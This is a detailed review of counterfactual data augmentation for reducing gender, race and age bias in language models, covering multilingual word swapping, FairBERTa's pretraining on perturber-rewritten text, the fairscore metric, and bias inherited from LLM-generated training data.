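Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, swapped gendered words in English and translated the result into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi, so that the translation system would handle grammatical agreement. They began with 20,000 sentences from the English Wikipedia that mention Indian topics such as food, places and religions. They used a list of 193 word pairs and added pairs of Indian first names, matched by similar spelling. They then fine-tuned multilingual models on the new text.

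Their measure, DisCo, fills templates such as "[person] likes to [blank]" with male and female names and reports the share, from 0 to 1, of the model's completions that depend on gender. Hindi verbs mark the subject's gender, so each template needed a male and a female version, which native speakers checked. The table gives the average over the six Indian languages for the models XLM-R, which covers about a hundred languages, and IndicBERT, which is designed for Indian ones.

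| Swapped text used for fine-tuning | XLM-R | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English only | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The tested language only | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The tested language and English | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Training on swapped English text lowered XLM-R's bias score from 0.78 to 0.61 in English but left it at 0.83 in Hindi. Training on several related languages together worked best. Vashishtha and colleagues attribute this to shared culture, but the six-language runs also used more text than the single-language ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Even at the best average score, 0.73, nearly three-quarters of the completions still depended on gender.

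Plain swapping can introduce grammatical errors in a language with gender agreement, such as Maltese. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) translated an English word list into Maltese and corrected it by hand, ending up with 193 pairs. Some English words had no Maltese equivalent, and others, such as "gal" and "chick", shared one. Galea and Borg applied the pairs to 411,000 sentences without adjusting the surrounding words. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% had grammatical errors.

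Galea and Borg still fine-tuned two Maltese versions of BERT on the resulting text. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal, the model trained only on Maltese went from 55.4 to 49.2, and its average score on the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) fell from 0.53 to 0.46. The multilingual model went from 51.2 to 48.8 on CrowS-Pairs, which they count as a reduction in bias, although both scores are equally far from 50. The Maltese CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, but the swaps dealt only with gender. English BERT, which they treated the same way, improved on CrowS-Pairs (60.5 to 55.6) but got worse on SEAT (0.62 to 0.75).

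The results for the word vectors were less encouraging. Before debiasing, the Maltese-only model placed *tabiba*, a female doctor, near the word for "incompetent" and *tabib*, a male doctor, near "competent". Afterwards the two words for "doctor" were still far apart, and professional adjectives were still closer to the male form. Galea and Borg judged this from two-dimensional plots, which they admit is subjective. They did not test how the ungrammatical sentences affected the models' command of Maltese, which is probably the most important thing to find out before using the method on a small language.

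Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Debias*, combined swapped Wikipedia text from English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They translated the word lists by machine and swapped terms for race and religion as well as gender ("African" with "European", "Jewish" with "Christian"). They measured bias as the distance between a model's score on a machine-translated CrowS-Pairs and the ideal score of 50. For gender bias in Spanish, the multilingual model mBERT was 4.26 points from the ideal before debiasing. Single-language CDA raised this distance to 22.81, while the five-language mixture lowered it to 3.78.

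Spanish agreement may not explain the 22.81, because single-language CDA also lowered another model, XLM-R, from 8.60 in Spanish to 0.26, the best Spanish result of any method tried on it. Liang and colleagues conclude that multilingual debiasing works better than single-language debiasing, but their averages over the four non-English languages don't support this for the swap by itself. On gender, mBERT scored 4.71 untreated, 9.97 with single-language CDA and 4.85 with the mixture, so the mixture left it almost unchanged. XLM-R scored 6.96, 3.20 and 4.73, so single-language CDA worked better there. On race, both kinds of swap made XLM-R worse. The researchers trained each model with a single random seed, which makes it difficult to tell whether swings this large are real effects or luck.

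There is better evidence for mixing languages with a different kind of edit, one that changes an example's correct label. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used a large language model to write such examples, and training on them in several languages worked noticeably better than training on English ones alone, particularly for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a word-swapping method that uses language models to choose the words and check the results. A human validator judged its gender swaps more grammatically and factually correct than those made with a plain dictionary. For age and religion, though, it could produce acceptable swaps for only a limited number of real-world sentences.

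Swapping is also complicated in languages such as French, where the masculine plural is used for mixed groups too. *Les étudiants* can mean male students or students in general, and swapping it for *les étudiantes* turns a mixed class into a class of women. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) reports that large language models still favour these masculine generics when answering everyday requests, and suggests rewriting the training text as a remedy. *GeNRe* (2025) presents a French rewriter that avoids choosing a gender by replacing masculine plurals with collective nouns, such as *la police* for *les policiers*, using a dictionary and grammatical rules. This works only where a suitable collective noun exists, and the paper cites earlier evidence that neutral wording may be less effective than other ways of countering the male bias of masculine generics.

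## Pretraining on demographically rewritten text: FairBERTa

In most of the experiments above, researchers swapped words from a list and then trained a small model or adjusted an already trained one. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues replaced the word list with a neural network that rewrites whole passages. They ran it over the entire training corpus of RoBERTa, a 2019 masked-prediction model similar to BERT, and trained a new model called FairBERTa from scratch on the result.

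### Teaching a model to rewrite

Qian and colleagues trained their rewriting model, the perturber, on pairs of passages that differ only in the demographic group of one person. No large collection of such pairs existed, so they hired 524 crowdworkers, who produced 98,583 pairs over five months for the Perturbation Augmentation NLP DAtaset (PANDA). The original passages came from Wikipedia, books, film reviews, and datasets for question answering and logical inference.

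Each passage went through three workers. The first marked the words that reveal someone's gender, race or age. The second recorded which group each word refers to. The third received one marked word and a target group, and rewrote the passage so that every reference to that person matched the new group. Workers could choose from three options for gender (man, woman, and "non-binary/underspecified"), six for race and ethnicity, taken from the US census, and five for age. Gender accounts for 70.0% of the rewrites, race for 14.7% and age for 14.6%, largely because English pronouns mark gender but not race or age.

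Four experts later checked 300 of the pairs. They found typos or unnatural wording in 18.0%, and an incomplete or incorrect rewrite in 25.7%, often because a worker had missed a pronoun in a long passage. Qian and colleagues deleted 43 pairs in which the rewrite had created a new slur or made a historically oppressed group the oppressor, such as by changing "white supremacy" to "cherokee supremacy".

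The perturber is BART, a text-to-text model with 406 million parameters, fine-tuned on PANDA. It takes the word to change, the target group and the passage, and outputs a rewritten passage. Qian and colleagues compared it with two rule-based tools, AugLy and TextFlint. One test sentence describes a woman who "bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". The perturber changed the woman to a man and wrote "his friends cheek", but kept the final "her", which refers to the friend. AugLy wrote the ungrammatical "him friends cheek", and TextFlint changed nothing. On average, the perturber's output was 5.20 word edits away from a human rewrite, compared with 7.88 for AugLy and 9.25 for TextFlint. The comparison slightly favours the perturber, because it was trained on rewrites that followed the same instructions as the human ones used in the test.

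The perturber changes one person at a time. Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, give the example of Torii, who pledges that "he and his men" will fight. The perturber turns Torii into Tara, and the men stay men. They count this as a weakness, and they also object to the cost of human-written pairs, which somebody would have to collect again for every new language. (Their own system generates its training pairs automatically.)

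### Rewriting the corpus without enlarging it

Qian and colleagues applied the perturber to the RoBERTa corpus as follows.

1. Take a passage of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Find every word in it that appears on a list of demographic terms.
3. List the possible changes, pairing each of those words with every group except its present one.
4. Pick one change at random, with equal probabilities, and let the perturber make it.
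5. Put the new passage in the place of the old one.

Passages with no demographic words stay as they are. This is a form of counterfactual data substitution, so the corpus doesn't grow, but the method rewrites every passage it can instead of choosing at random which ones to rewrite.

That detail means the procedure can reverse a skew instead of removing it. Suppose 100 passages each mention one doctor, of whom 80 are men and 20 are women. Rewriting turns 40 of the men into women and 40 into people of non-binary or unspecified gender. It turns 10 of the women into men and the other 10 into people of non-binary or unspecified gender. The new corpus has 10 men, 40 women and 50 doctors of non-binary or unspecified gender, so the four-to-one ratio of men to women has reversed. In practice, a passage of 256 tokens often mentions several people and only one of them changes, which leaves much of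 the old skew in place. The procedure weakens associations but doesn't guarantee parity, and its net effect depends on how many people a typical passage mentions.

Keeping the corpus size fixed let Qian and colleagues compare FairBERTa with a RoBERTa trained on the same amount of text. Training on the full 160GB corpus took 256 GPUs about three days. They also trained a smaller pair of models on the 16GB of the corpus that comes from books and Wikipedia. This smaller comparison is cleaner because they trained both models themselves. At 160GB they used the published RoBERTa as the baseline, so the two training runs may differ in more than the text.

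### FairBERTa against RoBERTa

HolisticBias puts descriptions of people into template sentences and checks, for each pair of descriptions, whether the model assigns a significantly higher likelihood to one set of sentences than to the other. The table's numbers for HolisticBias and WEAT/SEAT are the percentage of comparisons that reveal a bias, so lower is better. For CrowS-Pairs, the ideal score is 50.

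| Test | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| WEAT/SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |

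FairBERTa did better than RoBERTa in ten of the fourteen comparisons, equally well in one and worse in three. Scores on the association tests improved clearly at both sizes. On HolisticBias, the improvement for gender shrank from 16.2 points at 16GB to 4.9 at 160GB, and the cause is unclear. The larger corpus may contain more gender cues that the perturber doesn't change, including words like "surgeon" and "pink" that it is designed to leave alone. Or the published RoBERTa may be a less well-matched baseline. If the first explanation is right, the method may help less on much larger corpora.

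Age bias got worse on HolisticBias with 160GB of training data and on CrowS-Pairs with 16GB. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because people express it in many ways, including numbers, as in "I was born 25 years ago". That would explain why rewriting fails to reduce age bias, but not why it would increase it.

The CrowS-Pairs results could plausibly be due to chance. The benchmark has only 87 pairs about age, so the jump from 50.6 to 63.2 means the model preferred the stereotype in 55 pairs instead of 44. The gender improvement at 16GB is a single pair out of 262. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured how much such scores vary between ten copies of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds. On a revised CrowS-Pairs, the overall score varied by 3.94 points and the score for physical appearance, another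 small category, by 19.44. A different seed might therefore also produce the 3.7-point rise in FairBERTa's race score at 160GB. Item quality is another problem. According to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023), an earlier audit judged only 3% of the original CrowS-Pairs samples admissible. I would put little weight on this benchmark as evidence for or against FairBERTa.

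Rewriting the corpus did not appear to reduce accuracy. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. FairBERTa averaged 83.32 against RoBERTa's 83.26 with 16GB of training text, and 84.65 against 84.29 with 160GB.

*The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) searched RoBERTa and FairBERTa for "social bias neurons", the units that its method links to biased outputs. FairBERTa had almost as many as RoBERTa (10.06 on average, against 10.35). However, the two layers nearest the input held 26.0% of them in FairBERTa, against 2.9% in RoBERTa, and the layers nearest the output had many fewer. The paper suggests that bias this far from the output affects predictions less. If so, pretraining on rewritten text removed little of the bias and mostly moved it to layers where it has less effect. Gonen and Goldberg made a similar criticism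 about word vectors.

### Fairtuning and the fairscore

The perturber can also rewrite the labelled examples for a particular task. Qian and colleagues use the term "fairtuning" for fine-tuning on the rewritten examples. Each example keeps its label, on the assumption that a review of Sue's restaurant is just as positive when the name is changed to Yitong.

They use the same assumption to measure bias. Let $f$ be a classifier, $X$ a set of test examples that contain demographic information, and $\tilde x$ the perturber's rewrite of an example $x$. The fairscore is the share of predictions that change:

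$$F_S(f,X)=\frac{|\{x\in X : f(x)\neq f(\tilde x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

Despite the name, a lower fairscore is better. These are the averages over five GLUE tasks, in per cent:

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned on original examples | Fairtuned |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16GB | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| FairBERTa, 16GB | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| RoBERTa, 160GB | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| FairBERTa, 160GB | 3.57 | 3.19 |

Either kind of rewriting helped, and doing both gave the lowest score at each size. But at 160GB, fairtuning an ordinary RoBERTa gave a score of 3.23, and also pretraining on rewritten text lowered it by only 0.04. Fine-tuning took between 5 and 45 minutes on eight GPUs, so a developer who cares about one classification task would get nearly all of the benefit from fairtuning alone, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Rewriting the pretraining corpus is easier to justify when nobody knows in advance what the model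 will be used for.

Fairtuning lowered the average GLUE score by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Qian and colleagues describe accuracy as undamaged, which is roughly right, although the score fell in all four models. The fairscore did not improve on every task. On RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, fairtuning the larger FairBERTa raised the fairscore from 3.23% to 6.45%. Those percentages fit 4 and 8 changed answers out of 124, so the increase may be chance.

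A more serious problem is that the same perturber produces both the training data and the test. It also makes edits unrelated to demographics. In the examples from PANDA, it capitalises the first word of a sentence and changes "sympathised" to "sympathized". Such edits might change an ordinary classifier's answer, but a fairtuned classifier has been trained on many texts that contain them, and FairBERTa on even more. Any kind of demographic reference that the perturber misses is also left unchanged in both the training data and the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with the perturber's edits, and measuring how much would require a test set written by people or by a different system. HolisticBias, WEAT/SEAT and CrowS-Pairs don't use the perturber, and they gave the more mixed results.

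A fairscore of zero isn't always right either. "John saw his aunt" doesn't imply "John saw his uncle", but it does once the perturber has changed "aunt" to "uncle". An expert who labelled 125 rewritten examples disagreed with the original label on nine, or 7%, which is more than any average in the table. Most of those disagreements came from errors in the source data, so they don't show that rewriting changed 7% of the correct labels. A perfect classifier would probably still score above zero, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much. Qian and colleagues also warn against using the fairscore for hate speech, because some definitions cover only attacks on minoritised groups, so the correct label may depend on the target.

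### King Victor

Training a model on demographically rewritten text teaches it false history. In one PANDA passage, Queen Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, had to live with her mother. When asked to change her gender, both the crowdworker and the perturber replaced her with King Victor, who never existed. Experts who checked a sample of PANDA found a changed fact in 44.7% of the examples, counting every example that at least one of its two reviewers flagged.

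Qian and colleagues reply that they "embrace the counterfactuality" of such rewrites. They argue that researchers have no obligation to reproduce the world exactly and may describe an alternative past in which the first human on the moon was non-binary. They accept that the method suits some tasks poorly, such as misinformation detection. They also suggest that software that recognises references to known people could be used to stop the perturber from changing them.

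The reply works reasonably well for a model like RoBERTa, which people mostly fine-tune to classify text, but less well for a model that people ask about history. The GLUE results don't address this problem, because the six tasks don't test knowledge of facts such as who ruled Britain. Choosing the changes at random may make it worse. Qian and colleagues note that Queen Victoria could equally well become King Jacob, and other passages will leave her unchanged, so the model would learn from several conflicting accounts.

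Exempting known people from rewriting would protect the facts, but it would also leave much of the skew in place, as Lu and colleagues' grammatical intervention did by skipping anyone with a name. Many of the people mentioned in an encyclopedia are real and notable. If most of the physicists in the corpus are men because most famous physicists were men, a developer can't balance the corpus by rewriting alone and still keep every biography accurate.

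### Attempts since 2022

FairBERTa still appears to be the largest model pretrained from scratch on demographically rewritten text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) say that debiasing before or during pretraining remains rare because of its cost. They repeated the FairBERTa experiment with a BERT-like model and a corpus of 100 million words, using about 800 times fewer GPU-hours.

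Trhlik and colleagues used the original perturber but reconstructed the list of demographic words from its training data, because Qian and colleagues had not released the list. They left out age because those rewrites contained more errors. The perturber changed 84.9% of the passages, 79.0% for gender and only 5.9% for race. Bias, averaged over CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, fell further than with ordinary counterfactual data augmentation, and performance on grammar and world-knowledge tests rose slightly. Trhlik and colleagues think the perturber may have improved the word order of badly written sentences. The replication supports the main result, though it uses the same perturber and one of the same benchmarks as the original study.

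*Pythia* (2023) tested a much cruder edit on much larger models. The researchers started from saved copies of four models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of pretraining with every masculine pronoun changed to a feminine one. All four models gave fewer stereotyped answers on the coreference test WinoBias. The largest came to favour the opposite of the stereotype, and its ability to predict text barely changed. The experiment tested whether pronouns in the training data affect bias. It did not produce a balanced corpus, because the edit only went one way, but the results suggest that a developer might not need to rewrite all of the pretraining text.

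Yahia and colleagues followed several open models through more than 780 saved checkpoints and concluded that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, stereotype scores rose mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly level, even through the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. The Pythia result is compatible with their conclusion, but it also shows that early bias isn't permanent. The scores may stay level because the training text keeps repeating the same associations.

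Other groups have worked on larger corpora but have not completed the same experiment. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled over three million documents from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and identified sentences that speak negatively of a demographic group. They removed enough of these sentences to reduce the negative share to 1% for each group, after which "terrorist" appeared in sentences about Arab people 46% as often as before. They did not train a model on the filtered text, citing the "extreme cost".

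Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did rewrite text on that scale. They used a language model to turn harmful web text into 100 billion tokens of safer material, such as a parent explaining a photograph of a lynching to a child, and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They aimed to reduce harmful behaviour in general, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Training only on the safest text raised that rate from 38.8% to 43.8%, whereas including the rewritten material lowered it to 33.6%. They did not test for demographic bias, so the experiment shows that rewriting a very large corpus is feasible, but not how it would affect stereotypes.

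Developers more often filter text than rewrite it, and filtering has unpredictable effects on bias. In Yahia and colleagues' comparison, keeping only the top-rated 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias significantly, while having a large language model rewrite them reduced it surprisingly little, perhaps because the model added its own biases.

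Filters can also remove text about the people they are meant to protect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl. A filter based on a widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Filters for writing quality tended to remove a larger share of the sentences naming men. They also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found few attempts to correct such imbalances. Recent reports often give too little detail about filtering for outsiders to reproduce it, so a company could be rebalancing its pretraining data today without anyone else knowing.

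## Fine-tuning on counterfactual text written by large models

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model on rewritten text, so most debiasing experiments fine-tune a pretrained model on a much smaller corpus. Qian and colleagues needed almost 100,000 human-written pairs to train their perturber, but researchers can now have a general-purpose language model do the rewriting with little more than a prompt. Its rewrites read more naturally than those made with a word list, but the model has biases of its own.

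### Adding context to swapped sentences

Swapping words mechanically produces some odd sentences, and training on odd sentences can make a model worse at predicting ordinary ones. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, try to avoid this damage with a method called Context-CDA:

1. Swap the gendered words in each sentence of a corpus, using a word list.
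2. Ask a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase the swapped sentence with more context.
3. Measure how uncertain the target model (the smaller one they want to debias) is about the meaning of the result.
4. Discard the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.
5. Fine-tune the target model on the rest.

The measure in step 3 is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced. Ordinary entropy counts "the minister resigned" and "the minister stepped down" as two different outcomes, although they mean the same thing. To calculate semantic entropy, a program collects several outputs, puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other, and adds up the probabilities within each cluster. For clusters $C_1,\dots,C_n$ and a sentence $x$, the estimate is

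$$SE(x)\approx-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(C_j\mid x).$$

If ten equally likely outputs all mean the same thing, they form one cluster with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is 0, whereas the entropy over wordings is about 2.3. If the ten split evenly between two meanings, the semantic entropy is 0.69. Parihar and colleagues treat high semantic entropy as a sign that the target model finds the sentence ambiguous or too hard to learn from. They acknowledge that the filter may also discard useful complex examples.

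They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on news commentary. The table gives scores for two of these models. The ideal value is 50 for the stereotype score and CrowS-Pairs, and 100 for the other two metrics.

| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language modelling | Combined (icat) | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
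| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Plain CDA lowered BERT's language modelling score by 11 points and left it with a worse combined score than the untreated model. Context-CDA avoided most of that loss but improved the stereotype score by only about one point more than plain CDA did, so the added context mainly helps by preserving language modelling ability. The task-based tests also suggest that it adds little further debiasing. BERT was less biased after Context-CDA than after plain CDA when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the two methods were about equal on predicting occupations and on logical inference. For GPT-2, they were about equal on all three tasks.

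Parihar and colleagues also looked at the 20 gendered words that GPT-2 rated most likely to come next in StereoSet's sentences. The most common split was 13 female words and 7 male words before debiasing, and 12 and 8 after either method. This shift is small, and the paper's description of a reduced skew towards male words is hard to follow, since female words were in the majority both before and after debiasing.

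It is unclear how much each step contributes. Parihar and colleagues compared discarding 20%, 30% and 40% of the sentences, but the comparison didn't include a version without the filter. They also didn't fine-tune a model on the same news text without any swaps. A slightly earlier study included that control, and doing so changed the conclusions.

### Cleaner data, inconsistent models

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, the December 2025 study mentioned above for its checked word swaps, uses a four-stage procedure to clean a corpus of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia.

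First, GPT-4.1 proposes words that identify a demographic group, and a person reviews them. For gender, 142 pairs remained after the review. The reviewer rejected "manager" as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic, which addresses Hall Maudslay and colleagues' objection to that pair.

Second, a program counts the words for each group and calculates how far the groups are from equal shares. For $M$ groups with shares $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the score is

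$$DR=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|p_i-\frac1M\right|.$$

The corpus had 592,243 male words (72%) and 235,461 female words (28%), so its gender score was 0.22, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two groups.

Third, one language model flags sentences that may contain stereotypes, and a larger one identifies features of their wording, such as how far they generalise about a group. A regression model turns these features into a score for the strength of the stereotype, and the program deletes the sentences with the highest scores. For gender, it deleted 13,452 of 509,658 sentences. The detector correctly classified 79.9% of 134 real sentences that people had labelled.

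Fourth, the program replaces words for the larger group with words for a smaller one. The researchers compared a plain swap with a checked version, in which a language model usually chooses the new word and then reviews the sentence. The checked version also skips sentences about politics or history. A human validator judged 100 sentences for each method, and counted an unchanged sentence as correct if it should have been left alone.

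| Attribute | Score before | After plain swap | After checked swap | Plain decisions correct | Checked decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

The checked swap worked well for gender but barely changed the balance for age and religion. The researchers explain that English sentences often reveal someone's gender incidentally, through a pronoun, but writers seldom mention age or religion unless it is relevant.

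They then fine-tuned three models on the gender-balanced text with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on a similar amount of the original text. In the table, HellaSwag measures general ability, and higher is better. The ideal score is 0 on RedditBias and BBQ, and 50 on CrowS-Pairs. HONEST measures toxic completions, so lower is better.

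| Model and training text | HellaSwag | RedditBias | HONEST | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, none | 37.5 | −1.42 | 0.158 | 52.5 | 0.012 |
| Original text | 37.6 | −1.17 | 0.182 | 51.3 | 0.002 |
| Checked swap | 37.4 | −1.52 | 0.197 | 53.8 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 47.7 | −1.24 | 0.208 | 63.8 | 0.112 |
| Original text | 44.5 | −0.80 | 0.146 | 64.4 | 0.065 |
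| Checked swap | 44.2 | −1.08 | 0.159 | 61.6 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 60.0 | −4.75 | 0.147 | 64.1 | 0.112 |
| Original text | 53.6 | −1.16 | 0.124 | 60.3 | 0.016 |
| Checked swap | 54.6 | −1.55 | 0.121 | 62.5 | 0.077 |

Fine-tuning on the debiased text improved nine of the twelve bias scores relative to the untreated models, but only four relative to models fine-tuned on the original, biased text. Without the second comparison, the method would have looked successful. Some of these differences are small. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test of 320 pairs, so the 2.2-point difference between the last two rows amounts to seven pairs.

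Training on biased text may have reduced measured bias by weakening the models' preferences in general. The 8-billion-parameter model lost more than six points on HellaSwag, and, as StereoSet notes, a model that chooses at random gets a perfect stereotype score.

### What the models learned instead

The swapped text had an effect of its own, but the standard benchmarks mostly did not detect it. The same researchers had each model complete 2,000 sentences such as "The nurse is a", split evenly between stereotypically female and stereotypically male jobs. In the untreated 8-billion-parameter model, 71% of the gendered words for female jobs were female, and 79% of those for male jobs were male. After training on the original text, these figures were 60% and 80%. After training on the checked swap, they were 74% and 53%, so the stereotype for male jobs almost disappeared while the one for female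 jobs became slightly stronger. In the two smaller models, completions for female jobs rose to 87% and 95% female, and completions for male jobs also became mostly female.

One would expect this result from swapping in only one direction. Suppose a corpus has 240 male and 60 female doctors, and 10 male and 90 female nurses. Changing a fifth of the men in each job to women gives 192 male and 108 female doctors, and 8 male and 92 female nurses. The corpus now has 200 men and 200 women, but the link between nurses and women is stronger than before. Ordinary CDA swaps in both directions and would give equal numbers in each job.

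The balance score can't detect this problem, because it counts words regardless of what the sentences are about. It also doesn't show which group has more words. The plain swap changed about 190,000 sentences. If each lost at least one male word, the corpus must have ended up with more female words than male ones. The score of 0.121, which the researchers count as a 44% reduction in bias, would then mean about 62% female words and 38% male.

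They offer further reasons why cleaner data may not produce a fairer model. The fine-tuning set had 18.7 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the models had already learned from. Deleting stereotypes from such a small set doesn't contradict the ones a model already has, because that requires examples that go against them. *Position* (2026) makes a similar point, citing evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still change a model, as it did with the job completions, which changed a lot, but the training examples have to target the particular association that needs to change.

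### Biases of the model that writes the text

A language model that rewrites or invents training text may put its own stereotypes into it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, call the result bias inheritance. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write synthetic data, mixed it with real data and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. If $D_0$ is the real data and $D_a$ the synthetic data, the bias ratio is

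$$\gamma=\frac{|D_a|}{|D_0\cup D_a|},$$

and they set it to 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%.

They used professional biographies for gender and survey questions on social values for culture. In some prompts they asked for text about one person, and in others they described two people at the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". They also varied whether a prompt gave one characteristic or several, and whether it stated them outright or only implied them with a name. A neutral prompt for the biographies gave only the profession.

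The synthetic biographies made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's, regardless of the prompt or ratio. The salaries it recommended rose for both men and women, but more for men. When the model chose between eight equally qualified candidates, it picked Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often, and the neutral prompt produced the largest disparities. Prompts that compared two people generally did more harm than prompts about one person.

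The cultural results depended on the task. At ratios of 10% and 20%, synthetic data generally improved detection of spam, vulgarity, offensive language and hate speech. It made the model worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia, insults and other bias, and the decline grew with the ratio. In stories about characters with Arabic names, negative adjectives became more common at 20% and 50%.

When Li and colleagues repeated the process over several rounds, each with half real and half synthetic biographies, accuracy eventually fell for men as well.

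The direction of the bias varied between models, however. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters mostly behaved like Llama. But GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and chose women more often. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also shifted towards women. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training may explain its result. Synthetic text may therefore bias a model, but a developer can't assume that the bias will follow the familiar stereotype.

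They propose three kinds of misalignment as causes:

- **Values.** The model's answers to survey questions differed from those of real people, more so for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Spanish and Portuguese ones.
- **Groups.** Given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions, including software engineer.
- **Distributions.** The model's internal representations of synthetic and real text mostly formed separate clouds.

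These are conjectures, and the second is puzzling because it is unclear why accuracy fell for women if the synthetic data contained more of them. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the predominance of men in the pretraining data. What the biographies say about women may also matter more than how many women they cover, and swapping words doesn't fix what they say.

Each proposed cause has a matching remedy. The first puts a warning before the synthetic text, telling the model that it may contain bias. The second masks names and words that identify a group. The third adds a term to the training loss that pulls the average representation of synthetic text towards that of real text:

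$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\left\|\,\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{\text{synthetic}}[\phi(x,y)]\,\right\|^2,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's representation of a question and its answer. All three softened the fall in accuracy for women. The warning worked best there, although it sometimes backfired on text that compared two people. The added loss worked best for salaries and hiring, but with 50% synthetic data it did not always bring the model back to where it had been without any. Masking was usually the weakest for gender, and with GPT-4o-mini it left a gap between male and female candidates. Nothing helped much with the detection of cultural bias when the synthetic answers came from prompts that simply named a culture.

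Li and colleagues designed most of their prompts to elicit bias, so their results don't show that Context-CDA suffers from the same problem. There the larger model only elaborates on sentences whose genders have already been swapped. But it could still give a female engineer a family and a male one a promotion, and semantic entropy wouldn't detect that, because a stereotype can be perfectly clear. (Distillation can also pass on a teacher's bias.)

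*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed Gemma-2-2b-it through three generations of synthetic instructions and compared four remedies for bias. Contrastive augmentation cut bias on downstream tasks by 91% on average, but bias appeared higher on a measure based on word representations.

### Correlations that the edits leave alone

A counterfactual edit directly breaks only the correlations that involve whatever it changes. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out what this means for edits that change the correct label. In one of their examples, a woman stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in that conclusion makes it a contradiction, and a model trained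 on both versions learns to use the verb. But the number of children stayed the same while the label changed, so the model also learns that the number doesn't matter. It may then miss that "three children" would be a contradiction too.

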